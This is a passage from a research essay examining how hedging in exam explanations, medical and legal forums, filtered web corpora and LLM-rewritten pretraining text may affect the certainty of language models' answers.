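Researchers could use the largest public collections to measure how often explanations contain hedges. *MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) contains 193,155 questions from Indian postgraduate medical entrance exams, mock tests and online test series. Their explanations average 66 tokens (words or parts of words). *Medbullets*, a smaller source of medical questions, and the clinical challenges in the journal *JAMA* also include explanations, written by doctors and other medical professionals.

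No one seems to have published a count of hedges in any of these explanations. To make one, two people could independently mark the hedges in a random sample from each medical subject, then apply the same rules to textbook chapters on those subjects. They would need a large sample, because about 15 MedMCQA explanations add up to only 1,000 tokens. As with textbooks, they would also have to separate doubt about a diagnosis from variation among patients.

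A more revealing measure would follow the hedge from the question to the explanation:

retention rate = explanations that still hedge the correct answer ÷ questions that ask for the "most likely" answer

The invented question about the student would count as a loss because its explanation drops "most likely". The readers should also note whether each explanation names a fact that would change the answer.

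The people who compile these datasets remove some of the uncertainty themselves. Pal and colleagues left out questions with no best answer. *KorMedMCQA* (2024), a set of Korean licensing questions, excludes about 100 questions that had several correct answers. These exclusions make scoring easier, but they leave even fewer training examples with two acceptable answers.

Some AI researchers also treat ambiguous wording as a defect. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that checks AI test questions against 19 rules from education research, one of which bans ambiguous terms such as "mostly".

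### Essay exams

In law, essay questions are an exception to the single-answer format. A typical American law-school essay question describes a messy dispute and asks students to discuss the claims. Teachers commonly give credit for arguing both sides. A good essay about the painter would explain why starting work protects him, consider whether the homeowner could argue that the painter had only been preparing to perform, and end with what a court would probably decide. Such an essay resembles a lawyer's private memorandum. The public seldom sees those memoranda, but similar writing is on the web because some state bars, including California's, publish past essay questions with selected answers.

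Finance essays are less of an exception. In an example from the CFA Institute's *CFA Program Level III exam*, candidates must determine which of three bonds best meets an adviser's objective and justify their choice. In another, they must choose the most appropriate index and explain why each of the other two is less appropriate, so they discuss the alternatives but still have to pick one. When candidates are told to give two reasons, graders ignore a third, so they gain nothing by adding one just in case.

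### Exam questions in web corpora

Many exam questions are on the web, often with their answers. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) searched several huge text collections for 1,000 questions sampled from MMLU, a popular AI test that covers 57 subjects, including professional medicine, law and accounting. They cut each question into overlapping stretches of 50 characters and counted it as present in a collection if at least 80% of the stretches appeared there.

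| Text collection | MMLU questions present |
|---|---|
| The Pile, a pretraining dataset from 2020 | 13.2% |
| DCLM-baseline, a filtered web dataset for pretraining | 27.7% |
| An unfiltered web crawl from January 2025 | 13.5% |

Across all the AI tests checked, 83% of the matching questions in DCLM-baseline appeared with the correct answer in the same form as in the test, compared with 58% in the 2025 crawl. One finance question in that crawl asks what giving customers 60 days to pay instead of 30 "would likely result in". After the options, the web page gives only "Ans: A".

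These rates cover school and university subjects as well as professional ones. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) ran a smaller check in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* and looked separately at the subjects they classed as professional. They found 16 of those 126 questions (12.7%) online with the answer. For accounting it was four of nine, too few questions to generalise from. They used the search service Tavily, which Balepur and colleagues found unreliable for this purpose. In their test, a language model judged the search results, and its verdicts matched those of human searchers only 58% of the time with Tavily, compared with 71% with Google.

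Availability also varies between exams. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) reports that questions from Poland's general licensing exam appeared online much more often than those from its specialist exams, probably because every new doctor takes the general one and websites cater to them. *PersianMedQA* (2025) reports a search for fewer than 50 questions from Iranian residency exams, which found no exact match for the vast majority. Many of the best explanations are also behind paywalls or licences. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions* (2024) uses questions from Medbullets and *JAMA*, but the *JAMA* set couldn't be republished. The paper estimates that the models of the time had seen at most 10% of either set.

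A web search can only suggest what a model was trained on, but OpenAI once checked GPT-4's training data. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the data contained 18.5% of 1,080 practice questions for specialists in internal medicine and none of 400 questions from the bar exam. GPT-4 scored slightly lower on the medical questions in its training data (73%) than on the rest (75%), so memorised answers don't seem to have raised its score. The comparison can't show whether GPT-4 picked up the questions' style. The result also may not apply to newer models.

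### Could such a small genre matter?

The strongest reason to doubt the influence of exam questions is how few there are. An average MedMCQA question, including its options and explanation, is about 90 tokens long, so the whole collection has about 17 million tokens. At roughly six bytes a token, that is about 100 megabytes, or six millionths of the 17 terabytes in DCLM-baseline. A thousand collections of that size would make up less than 1% of DCLM-baseline. But developers can raise the share by selecting web text that improves exam scores or by rewriting web pages as questions and answers.

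The volume of each kind of text may matter less if a model draws mainly on the texts that most resemble the user's request. An exam-preparation question describes one person's situation and asks what is wrong or who will win, and the answer follows immediately. Someone who writes "I've had a sore throat and a fever for ten days. What is it?" is asking in almost the same form. Textbooks are less similar because they describe diseases in general, as are court judgments, which decide disputes between other people.

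But that person hasn't mentioned a spleen or a blood test. An exam answer is justified by the facts in the question, so it is in effect a conditional answer with the conditions stated first. A model could learn from this to commit to an answer when the facts support it, which is the right lesson, or it could learn to commit whether or not they do. Exam questions do little to teach the difference, because examiners try to remove every question in which an important fact is missing.

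Some questions teach another kind of caution, because the correct answer is a test rather than a diagnosis. In one question from the NBME guide, a woman has a hot, swollen knee, and the correct "next step in diagnosis" is to draw fluid from the joint. A model that imitated this answer would recommend a test before naming a disease, but it would still recommend only one test.

Researchers could test which lesson a model has learned by giving it the question about the student twice, once in full and once without the spleen and blood test findings. A model that had learned only the form would answer "glandular fever" just as readily both times.

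## How certain are the answers on advice forums?

Forum answers probably hedge more than exam answers, but there is little evidence. The only large count of hedges covers mostly technical websites, where a few common hedges appear about twice as often in answers as in questions. No one seems to have published a hedging rate for medical, legal or personal-finance forums. For those, the only evidence is the length of replies, some examples, and a few counts of related habits, such as referring people to a doctor.

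People who post on forums often leave out facts that an exam question would include. Anyone answering carefully has to ask about these facts or explain how they would change the answer.

### A count from Stack Exchange

Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer websites, the largest of which is about programming. Its posts are part of the Pile, a pretraining dataset from 2020. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou and colleagues searched these posts for five hedges and seven boosters.

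| Uses per million words | Questions | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| All five hedges | 222.3 | 436.2 |
| "I think" | 162.2 | 302.7 |
| The other four hedges | 60.1 | 133.5 |
| All seven boosters | 279.6 | 103.7 |
| "I know" | 245.2 | 69.0 |
| The other six boosters | 34.4 | 34.7 |

(The paper's main text gives the totals as if they belonged to "I'm sure" and "It must be" for the boosters, and "It could be" and "Maybe it's" for the hedges. The appendix has the full lists.)

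The other four hedges are also about twice as common in answers as in questions, so the result for hedges doesn't depend on "I think". The difference in boosters disappears when "I know" is excluded. That phrase is a doubtful sign of certainty, because a search for it would also find "How do I know whether" and "as far as I know".

In these figures, the people answering sound less sure than the people asking, even though they are supposed to know more. This is some evidence against the idea that models learned their confidence from forums. But the five hedging phrases are still rare. They occur about 64 times per 1,000 answers, so at least 93% of answers contain none of them. Many of those answers may hedge in other ways, since the list leaves out "probably" and most uses of "may" and "might".

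Some hedges express politeness rather than doubt. Zhou and colleagues read 100 uses of "I think" in answers and found that 25 politely introduced an instruction or a correction, as in "I think you meant to write". Phrases that sound certain don't always express certainty either. In 34 of 100 uses of "I'm sure" in questions, the writer was admitting ignorance or trying to fit in, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error". Of 100 uses of "100%", 22 expressed doubt, often as "I'm not 100% sure", and only three expressed complete certainty.

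Technical answers may be a poor guide to medical ones. A programmer can often test a suggestion in a minute, so a wrong answer does little harm and someone soon corrects it. A patient may not find out for months that a reassuring reply was wrong.

Zhou and colleagues made these counts to explain why GPT-3 had answered trivia questions more accurately after a hedge than after a booster. Accuracy was lowest after phrases that presuppose the answer is true. GPT-3 named only 14% of capital cities correctly after "We realize it's", but named all of them correctly after many other phrases. The researchers suspected that GPT-3 associated boosters with people who were asking questions and didn't know the answer, but the equal rates without "I know" weaken that explanation. The gap was much smaller with GPT-4, which scored 82% after a hedge and 79% after a booster.

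### Doctors on Reddit

Anyone can answer a question on r/AskDocs, Reddit's main forum for medical questions, but the moderators check the credentials of health professionals and label their replies. Researchers can therefore study verified doctors' replies separately.

Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, randomly sampled 195 questions that a verified doctor had answered in October 2022. The questions averaged 180 words and the doctors' replies averaged 52. A quarter of the replies had 17 words or fewer, which leaves little room to discuss a second diagnosis. In 94% of cases, only one doctor replied, and only once.

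Ayers and colleagues print several examples. They paraphrased posts to protect the patients, so the exact hedges may not be the doctors' own.

| Patient's worry | Doctor's reply, shortened | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Going blind after bleach splashed into an eye | "Sounds like you will be fine." Flush the eye, and call Poison Control if you like. | One light hedge and one answer |
| Bleeding, with a painful swelling | "Could be an infected pilonidal cyst." See a doctor. | One hedge, one diagnosis and a referral |
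| A blow to the head | Go to the emergency room if any of eight symptoms appears in the next 24 hours. | No hedge, but a conditional answer |
| A cough that has lasted three or four weeks | It "just takes time", but if it is worse at night, it may be mild asthma. | Hedged and conditional |

The reply about the head injury is the most useful of the four to a worried patient, and a search for listed hedge words would find none in it.

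Doctors sometimes decline to answer a question as asked because it rests on a false assumption. Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *MedRedFlag*, looked for such replies in 33,090 pairs of questions and doctors' answers from r/AskDocs. They used GPT-5 to summarise the question the patient asked and the one the doctor seemed to answer, and to flag pairs where the two differed. After filtering, this left 1,103 replies that corrected a false assumption, or 3.3% of the total. A doctor checked 60 unflagged pairs and found one that should have been flagged. At that rate the true share would be about 5%, though this estimate rests on a single missed case.

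In some of these exchanges, the patient wanted a prediction that nobody could make, or had left out too much information. The doctors often asked for more details or explained that population statistics don't establish what will happen to one person. Exam questions teach this behaviour least. Other corrections are quite firm. In one of the paper's examples, a patient finds a small bump in their armpit and asks for the best treatment for lymphoma, and the doctor replies that lymphoma is rare and the bump is probably harmless.

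The 3% to 5% range doesn't measure how often doctors ask for more facts, because a doctor can answer the original question and still ask something, and Sambara and colleagues dropped pairs in which the doctor used information from elsewhere in the thread. But long exchanges do seem to be uncommon. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) started from about 1.8 million posts on r/AskDocs and ended with 2,437 threads in which a patient and a doctor kept talking. Its filters removed plenty of other material too, so these figures don't give the rate of long exchanges.

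### Referrals and refusals

The closest thing to a referral rate for online medical advice is nearly thirty years old and comes from email. *Towards ethical guidelines for dealing with unsolicited patient emails and giving teleadvice* describes a test in which two researchers, Eysenbach and Diepgen, posed as a patient with an acute skin problem and wrote to 58 doctors and webmasters. Half replied. Of those:

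- 93% advised the patient to see a doctor.
- 59% named the correct diagnosis.
- 31% refused to give advice without seeing the skin.
- 17% gave detailed advice on treatment.

At least half of those who replied must therefore have both named the diagnosis and told the patient to see a doctor, as in "This is shingles, so see a doctor today." That reply has no hedge, but the referral protects the patient from a wrong diagnosis because a second opinion will soon follow. A model that copied the diagnosis without the referral would leave out the more important part of the reply.

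Only 29 people replied to the test, and they were writing privately. Doctors who post in public may be more careful, or may assume that someone else has already told the patient to get examined.

### Experts and everyone else

Most people who give medical advice online are not doctors. The same review describes a study of one discussion group in which 732 messages gave medical information, and trained health professionals wrote only 37 of them. The professionals gave no source in 68% of their messages, compared with 30% for everyone else. With only 37 messages, the exact figure means little, but it makes sense that a doctor would feel less need to explain where a claim came from. A model trained on such messages can learn to leave out sources without having the medical training that justified doing so.

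Studies of verified doctors therefore describe a small and unusual part of forum writing. Other users' hedging is harder to measure, partly because a few people write so many of the posts. In *Bladder cancer discussed on the internet*, a study of a patients' discussion board, five people wrote about a third of the 4,596 responses. If two of them wrote "definitely" a lot, the whole board would look confident. The study found tentative language in half of the 366 opening posts but didn't report a comparable figure for the responses.

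Researchers have searched for hedges in forum answers from only a few professions, including therapists. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025) counted phrases such as "possibly" and "it depends" in therapists' public answers on the website Counsel Chat. The therapists used fewer of these phrases per answer than language models did, but the models' replies were much longer, and the paper gives no rate per word.

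### Legal forums

Readers of r/legaladvice, Reddit's largest forum for legal questions, can't tell which answers come from lawyers unless the writer says so, according to Above the Law's *This Week In Legal Tech*. Stanford Law School's *Inside the Reddit Forum Where Panicked People Ask Strangers For Legal Help* quotes the law professor Deborah Rhode, who argues that experience with a type of problem predicts good help much better than a legal qualification does. But readers can't check a stranger's experience either, so they have to rely largely on how the answer is worded.

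Vice reports that the forum's rules require people to state which city and state they are in. Some put the location in the title, as in "[Baltimore, MD] Urban Explorers", which appears in a collection of posts on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. An unhedged answer to that post can be correct because readers know it concerns Maryland, but the same answer would be misleading if a model repeated it to someone in Texas.

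Some answers express no uncertainty. In another collection on Hugging Face, a worker who has strained their back and is about to lose their job for not disclosing a medication asks whether they have a case. Someone replies in two sentences that the employer doesn't have to keep them but is "still liable for your injury and medical damages". The writer doesn't hedge, ask how the injury happened or suggest a lawyer, although compensation rules differ between states. One reply can't show how common such answers are.

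In *Disseminating legal information on online law forums in English and Italian*, Diani (2023) studied two websites where legal professionals answer the public's questions for free. She read 163 British and 215 Italian threads closely but didn't count hedges. Her British examples vary a good deal in how certain they sound. One lawyer begins "yes you can make a claim as a passenger", then lists the two circumstances in which passengers can claim. Another writes that a claim "would most likely be against the property/flat block owner", and that if the council owns the building, "chances are" it is responsible for the bike storage too.

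The second answer is appropriate for a lawyer who has read only a short post. The first is nearly as good, since conditions follow the "yes", but a reader in a hurry may miss them. The British site belongs to a legal practice that offers to take on injury claims. It has a commercial reason to tell people they can claim, so its confidence may come partly from marketing.

More careful answers may never become public. The American Bar Association's Free Legal Answers service makes users agree to "give all the information" they know before a volunteer lawyer replies. It also promises that the lawyers won't share the questions unless a judge orders it. These exchanges, like law firms' private memoranda, are unlikely to reach a training corpus.

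### Money forums and paid sites

Nobody seems to have counted hedges on r/personalfinance, the best-known Reddit forum for questions about savings and debt. Its regulars often direct newcomers to a standard order of steps, such as building an emergency fund before investing. This makes some answers predictable, but the steps depend on facts such as the interest rate on a debt and whether an employer contributes to a pension.

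Betting forums are a more extreme case. *Prediction market visualizations, betting, and uncertainty* (2026) examined Reddit discussions of charts that show the odds of an event. In 17 cases, users moved from reading a chart to deciding how to act on it. One saw that a team had a 47% chance of winning, called it "a coiled spring" and announced a $1,000 bet, expressing conviction even though the chart showed the exact odds. Another user warned a bettor that they had misread what the market was about. People asking how to pay off a credit card are presumably calmer, so these discussions are poor evidence about ordinary money advice.

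Paid sites might encourage more careful answers because the expert has a reputation to protect, but they might also encourage more definite ones because paying customers want an answer. *Emerging Patient-Driven Health Care Models*, a 2009 review, reported that MedHelp charged $22 to ask a doctor a question, and that the answers on such sites were usually public. It described the doctors as willing to give a "preliminary and well-caveated diagnosis", though this was an impression and not based on a count. Linguists have also studied the legal section of the paid site JustAnswer, but Diani's summary of that work gives no hedging rates.

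### Votes, rules and disclaimers

Reddit says its communities develop their habits as moderators enforce rules and members vote posts and comments up or down. Highly rated comments usually appear first, so votes affect which answers people read and imitate.

Whether voters punish hedging is unknown, but experiments on persuasion suggest they might. *From Delays to Densities* (2024) reviews evidence that hedges make an argument seem less sound and its author less credible, and that people are more easily persuaded by arguments without them. But it also cites a study in which readers trusted descriptions of medical research more when they contained hedges. Voters might therefore reward caution on r/AskDocs and confidence on a forum about shares.

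Votes affect datasets more directly. The collection that Sambara and colleagues started from keeps only the top-voted doctor's reply to each question. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* did the same for 50 questions from 2025. If two doctors disagreed in a thread, a model trained on such a collection would be trained on only one of their replies, with no sign of the disagreement.

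On Law Stack Exchange, the person who asked a question can mark one reply as "accepted", though they may be the least able to judge it. *Turning to Online Forums for Legal Information* (2025) examined 94 accepted answers about European data protection law because other users may assume that an accepted answer is correct and act on it.

Readers could correct an overconfident answer in the comments, but perhaps few do. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) studied how Reddit users respond to posts about AI-generated legal advice. In specialist legal forums, 65.9% of the reactions discussed the legal substance, but posts received only 2.5 reactions on average.

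Moderators on r/AskDocs ban pseudoscience, payment for answers and AI-generated text. On r/legaladvice, according to Vice, moderators delete many comments for being abusive, off-topic or in favour of something illegal. Vice also reported that about 60% of the 21 moderators described themselves as lawyers. None of these rules requires answers to express uncertainty. The rules probably make the remaining answers more accurate, but a confident wrong answer can easily stay up if it doesn't break any of them.

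The forum r/legaladvice has a general disclaimer at the top. A law firm's guide, *Reddit Legal Advice*, quotes its advice to "See a local attorney for the best answers to your questions." Individual writers therefore have less reason to add their own warnings, and a dataset made from the threads alone would leave the disclaimer out.

Researchers could measure the effect of votes on r/AskDocs fairly easily by taking questions that at least two verified doctors had answered and checking whether the higher-voted reply had fewer hedges, conditions or referrals. They would need to compare replies of similar length posted at about the same time, because early replies have longer to collect votes.

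## How much of this writing reaches a model, and what happens to its hedges on the way?

Text about health, money and the law makes up about a sixth of a typical web corpus, but professional genres such as research articles are probably only a small part of that. Developers then filter the text and often have a language model rewrite some of it. Most models tested on scientific and medical sentences raise the certainty of a claim more often than they lower it. Researchers don't yet know whether this also happens when developers rewrite text for pretraining.

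### Medicine, law and finance on the web

Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (*Organize the Web*, 2025) labelled a cleaned 200-billion-token corpus from this archive by topic and, separately, by format. They trained a small model to copy a much larger model's labels, then ran it on every page. The two models agreed on more than 90% of the pages where the larger one was confident.

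By topic, health made up 6.5% of the text, finance and business 7.5%, and crime and law 3.1%. By format, personal blogs made up 22.9%, academic writing 2.7%, question-and-answer forums 0.8%, and legal notices 0.6%.

The topics are much broader than the professional genres. A page about health can be a clinic's advertisement or a runner's diary, and "finance and business" probably includes many pages where companies describe what they sell. Wettig and colleagues had no separate categories for textbooks, exam questions, court opinions or company filings, so their figures don't show how common those genres are.

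For medical research, a rough estimate is possible. Topic and format were nearly independent of each other in this corpus, so one can multiply the two shares:

0.065 × 0.027 ≈ 0.18% of the text

The same method gives 1.5% for personal blogs about health, or about eight times as much. The real gap is probably narrower, because academics write more about health than about fashion, for example. Even 0.18% of a 10-trillion-token corpus would be 18 billion tokens, enough for more than two million research articles of 8,000 tokens each. The corpus would contain plenty of hedged medical writing, but far more health writing by people who aren't academics.

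### Collections with professional text added

Developers can also add professional text directly. The Pile included papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles, and from the preprint server arXiv, as Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) note in *Common Corpus*. Their collection contains about 2 trillion tokens of text that is openly licensed or free of copyright. Government, legal and financial documents make up 407 billion of these tokens. About 23 billion are financial (about 1% of the collection), and the rest are legal and administrative (roughly 19%).

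Copyright probably explains much of this imbalance. Anyone can usually reuse statutes and judgments, while publishers own the textbooks and brokers own the analysts' reports.

Some newer collections contain an even larger share of law. *Manacá-1B* (2026) describes a Brazilian Portuguese model's 20-billion-token corpus, 24% of which is legal and legislative text. *PoliLegalLM* (2026) describes a Chinese model specialising in law and politics. Its 140-billion-token training set includes 50 billion tokens of court judgments but only 2 billion of legal books and academic papers, a ratio of 25 to one. Before the developers sampled the texts, the ratio was nearly 80 to one. Training on this collection would expose a model to many more rulings than discussions of whether a ruling was right.

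These are small or specialised models, and their proportions may be unusual. Leading companies don't publish the make-up of their training data. Some developers state the total size, which Langlais and colleagues put at 14 to 36 trillion tokens for recent documented models. All the legal and administrative text in Common Corpus would make up about 1% to 3% of a training set that size, and the financial documents would make up less than 0.2%.

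### What quality filters keep

Developers usually discard most of the web text they collect. After removing duplicates and obvious junk, many use a small model to score the remaining pages and keep those with the highest scores. The FineWeb-Edu filter scores pages for educational value and was trained on ratings by Meta's Llama 3 70B. The DCLM filter gives higher scores to pages that resemble a reference set made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4.

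Wettig and colleagues compared the text that each filter kept with the original corpus. They also estimated which mixture of topics and formats would best prepare a model for the multiple-choice test MMLU.

| Share of text | Original corpus | FineWeb-Edu filter | DCLM filter | Mixture for MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 6.5% | 14.3% | 7.6% | 14.0% |
| Finance and business | 7.5% | 3.7% | 5.9% | 3.3% |
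| Crime and law | 3.1% | 2.2% | 3.3% | 5.7% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% | 16.8% |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% | 6.8% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Legal notices | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The FineWeb-Edu filter more than doubles the share of health pages and more than triples the share of academic writing, but it halves the share of finance and business pages. This is probably because many health pages explain a subject, while many business pages are advertisements. If so, the filter mostly removes marketing and may keep the pages that teach finance.

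Filtering could make the remaining text either more hedged or less. Research articles are among the more hedged genres, so tripling the share of academic writing makes the text more hedged. But the share of knowledge articles, such as encyclopedia entries, grows even more, and these mostly state accepted facts, which writers seldom hedge. We would have to count the hedges before and after filtering to know which effect is larger.

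A filter also chooses among pages of the same kind. Wettig and colleagues tested how much this matters by copying each filter's proportions of topics and formats but picking the pages at random. The FineWeb-Edu proportions alone produced 84% of that filter's average gain in test scores, but the DCLM proportions produced only 35%, so most of the DCLM filter's benefit must come from the particular pages it keeps. Because the DCLM filter's reference set is mostly GPT-4 conversations, these may be pages that sound like an AI assistant. If GPT-4 answered confidently, the filter could favour confident pages in every genre, though the study didn't test this.

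### Selecting text for exam scores

To find the best mixture for MMLU, Wettig and colleagues trained 512 small models on random mixtures of text and measured how well each one predicted the correct answers. They then fitted a statistical model to these results and used it to search for a better mixture. They capped each category at 6.5 times its original share, and academic writing reached 6.2 times.

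MMLU mostly tests academic knowledge, so it makes sense that academic writing helps. Forums may help because a question followed by an answer looks much like an exam item. The best mixture depends heavily on the test. For HellaSwag, which tests common sense about everyday situations, academic writing fell to 1.9% of the mixture and tutorials rose to 20.2%.

A developer who selects text to raise a model's exam scores may therefore end up with more hedges in the corpus, because research articles contain so many. This counts against the idea that pursuing exam scores makes training text more confident, though it may still have that effect in other ways, for example if developers add many practice questions.

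### When only the abstract gets through

A hedge that appears in a professional text can still disappear before a model trains on it. In this invented example, a claim about a migraine drug loses its qualifications in two steps:

| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Full article | Drug A may shorten migraine attacks, but everyone in our trial was under 50. |
| Abstract | Drug A may shorten migraine attacks. |
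| Abstract rewritten as an FAQ | Does drug A help with migraine? Yes, it shortens attacks. |

The abstract keeps the hedge but leaves out the patients' age, which a 70-year-old reader would need to know. The FAQ leaves out both. Most claims probably lose less than this one.

Publishers often charge for an article but show its abstract for free, so a web crawler may collect only the abstract. This can also happen with free articles. Langlais and colleagues point out that crawlers mostly retrieve web pages, such as the page with a paper's abstract, and not the PDF of the full paper.

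*Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) examined whether claims are stronger in abstracts than in the rest of the article. Thelwall took up to 5,000 articles from each of eight journals from the open-access publisher MDPI, covering subjects from healthcare and agronomy to electronics and the humanities. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, identified each article's main result, then rated from 1 to 10 how strongly the authors claimed it in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions. About 14,000 articles received all three ratings.

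In six of the eight journals, claims were weakest in the discussion section. Claims in *Healthcare*, the journal closest to medicine, were strongest in the abstract. The strength of claims varied little between sections in the humanities and social science journals.

GPT-OSS produced all the ratings, and Thelwall didn't compare them with human ones. He argued that this was unnecessary because the question was how a language model would interpret the text. That argument is reasonable for a model that summarises an article for a user, but in pretraining a model learns to predict the words and doesn't rate them. GPT-OSS was also given the whole article when it rated the abstract, so the discussion section may have influenced that rating. Since every article was free to read, the effect of paywalls is an inference from the differences between sections.

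The result fits the hand counts of medical articles, in which most hedges appeared in the discussion. In the BioScope corpus, though, the share of sentences with a hedge was almost as high in abstracts as in full papers, so a model trained only on abstracts would still learn to write "may". It would learn less about the limits of each study, because authors mostly explain those in the discussion.

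There is no public count of how many articles reach the leading models only as abstracts. Developers of open models often use only articles they may legally share. *ModernELECTRA* (2026), for example, describes a corpus whose PubMed Central articles all come from the Open Access subset. Large companies can pay for more, and Thelwall cites a 2024 news report that publishers were selling papers to AI developers. Developers are also getting better at using PDFs. In the *ModernELECTRA* corpus, text from educational and technical PDFs grows from 4% of the first training stage to 20% of the third. The problem of missing full text may therefore be shrinking.

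### Web pages rewritten as lessons and FAQs

Good web text is limited, so developers increasingly have a language model rewrite it before pretraining. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) compared two methods in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. For rephrasing, they told a model to rewrite web pages in clear English like Wikipedia's, or as questions and answers. For synthetic textbooks, they gave the model only a topic or an outline drawn from web pages and had it write the chapters.

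A rephrased page can keep or lose the hedges of the original, but a synthetic textbook has no original text, so all of its hedging comes from the model that wrote it. If that model is overconfident, the textbook will probably be too, even if human textbook authors are careful.

Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models on different mixtures of data. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same prediction error five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. The best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%.

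Developers now rewrite training text on a very large scale. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) created FinePhrase, a public dataset of 486 billion tokens. They used SmolLM2, a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, to turn web pages into FAQs, tutorials, tables and maths problems. They also mention that the developers of an earlier project, Nemotron-CC, rephrased two trillion tokens.

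The instructions give the model little reason to keep a hedge. For FAQs, Niklaus and colleagues asked it to work out what readers would want to know and provide "clear, direct answers". The tutorial instructions require it to preserve "all essential information", and a Nemotron-CC prompt for textbook-like passages forbids it to "add or alter details". Neither mentions how certain the original was, so a small model could easily interpret either one as allowing it to change "may help" to "helps".

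Niklaus and colleagues judged each method by training models on its output and giving those models 12 tests of knowledge, reading, reasoning and maths. Models can score well on these tests even when their training text is inaccurate in some respects. Only 68% of the maths problems that SmolLM2 wrote had complete solutions, compared with 100% for a Qwen 3 model of the same size. Yet models trained on SmolLM2's text scored higher, apparently because that text was more varied. A developer who chooses a rewriting method by test scores alone might therefore not notice if it removes hedges.

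### From "may" to "is"

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how rewriting affects certainty. The researchers gave 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports to five models: GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 8B.

Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, compared each original sentence with the new version and judged which sounded more certain. The sentences weren't labeled as original or new, and the model judged each pair twice, once in each order.

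| Task | Sentences whose certainty changed, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase a scientific finding | 37.5% to 64.0% |
| Rewrite the finding as newspaper reporting | 44.3% to 75.3% |
| Paraphrase a radiology sentence | 24.3% to 38.3% |
| Simplify a radiology sentence for a patient | 12.5% to 26.8% |

These figures include both increases and decreases in certainty. Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. However, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama raised and lowered it about equally often on scientific findings, and Llama lowered the certainty of radiology sentences more often than it raised it.

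Tentative sentences were the most likely to become more certain when models paraphrased them. All the models except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the least certain scientific findings. In one radiology example, the original listed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as one of several possible explanations for an abnormality on the image. Qwen's paraphrase left out the other diagnoses and stated that the disease was the cause.

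Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five successive paraphrases. For scientific findings, most of the change happened in the first round. Repeated paraphrasing may matter for pretraining, because some of the web pages that developers rewrite are probably AI paraphrases already.

Belem and colleagues checked the judge against 129 people on 240 sentence pairs. Its ratings matched the group's average better than a typical participant's did. But the participants agreed only weakly with one another, so many of the changes must have been slight, and readers might not notice them in a single sentence.

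The researchers also tested whole documents, which is closer to what happens in pretraining. When models paraphrased, summarised or otherwise rewrote 500 academic abstracts, they changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims, raising it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. Changes were less common than with single sentences, but the bias towards certainty was much stronger. The researchers haven't yet checked these certainty ratings against human ones.

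Larger models were not reliably better at preserving certainty. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of findings in the newspaper task, compared with 75% for Haiku, but the two performed almost equally on radiology paraphrases. GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-5.4 nano in the newspaper task. Telling the models to preserve certainty helped somewhat. Combined with instructions to keep the meaning and not invent anything, it reduced the share of scientific sentences whose certainty changed to about 40%, and made increases and decreases roughly equal.

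Journalists' own reports of the findings used in the newspaper task differed in certainty from the originals in 24% of cases, well below the rate for any of the five models. The journalists had other aims and more context, so this doesn't show that they would do better than the models at the same task.

### How many hedges survive pretraining rewrites?

Belem and colleagues didn't test FAQs or textbook chapters, formats that developers often use for pretraining, or any legal or financial text. The pretraining studies cover those two formats but don't report how many hedges survive. Kang and colleagues measured prediction error, and Niklaus and colleagues measured test scores and variety.

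*Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026) compares French medical web pages before and after rewriting, but only on their density of medical terms and their educational quality. Someone could do the same for hedges using FinePhrase, since both the rewritten pages and the originals are public. They could take a sample of health pages and check whether each hedge and condition survives in the FAQ or tutorial made from the page.

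Until someone does this, simple arithmetic gives an idea of the possible effect. Suppose that 30% of a corpus is rewritten text and that rewriting removes half of its hedges:

0.30 × 0.50 = 15% of the hedges in the corpus

Most hedges would survive, so rewriting on this scale couldn't make a cautious corpus sound certain. But losing the others might affect a model's answers by more than 15%, because FAQs, like exam questions, closely resemble exchanges with a user.

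### Newer scientific abstracts

Scientists' own writing is changing too, and newer corpora include it. Thelwall reports that Yao and colleagues (2023) counted hedges in 2,652 articles from the journal *Science* and found that they became less common between 1997 and 2021, a decline that began long before ChatGPT.

In *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, Hubarava and Ineichen (2026) analysed almost 640,000 preprint abstracts from arXiv and the medical research server medRxiv. They used word lists to count hedges and expressions of certainty, then compared the trends before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

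One study reports that hedging declined in all three arXiv fields it covered (artificial intelligence, statistics and quantitative biology) but increased in medRxiv. Its estimates describe changes in trend, so they don't show how much more or less common hedges have become. For example, if hedging had been rising and then levelled off, that would count as a downward change.

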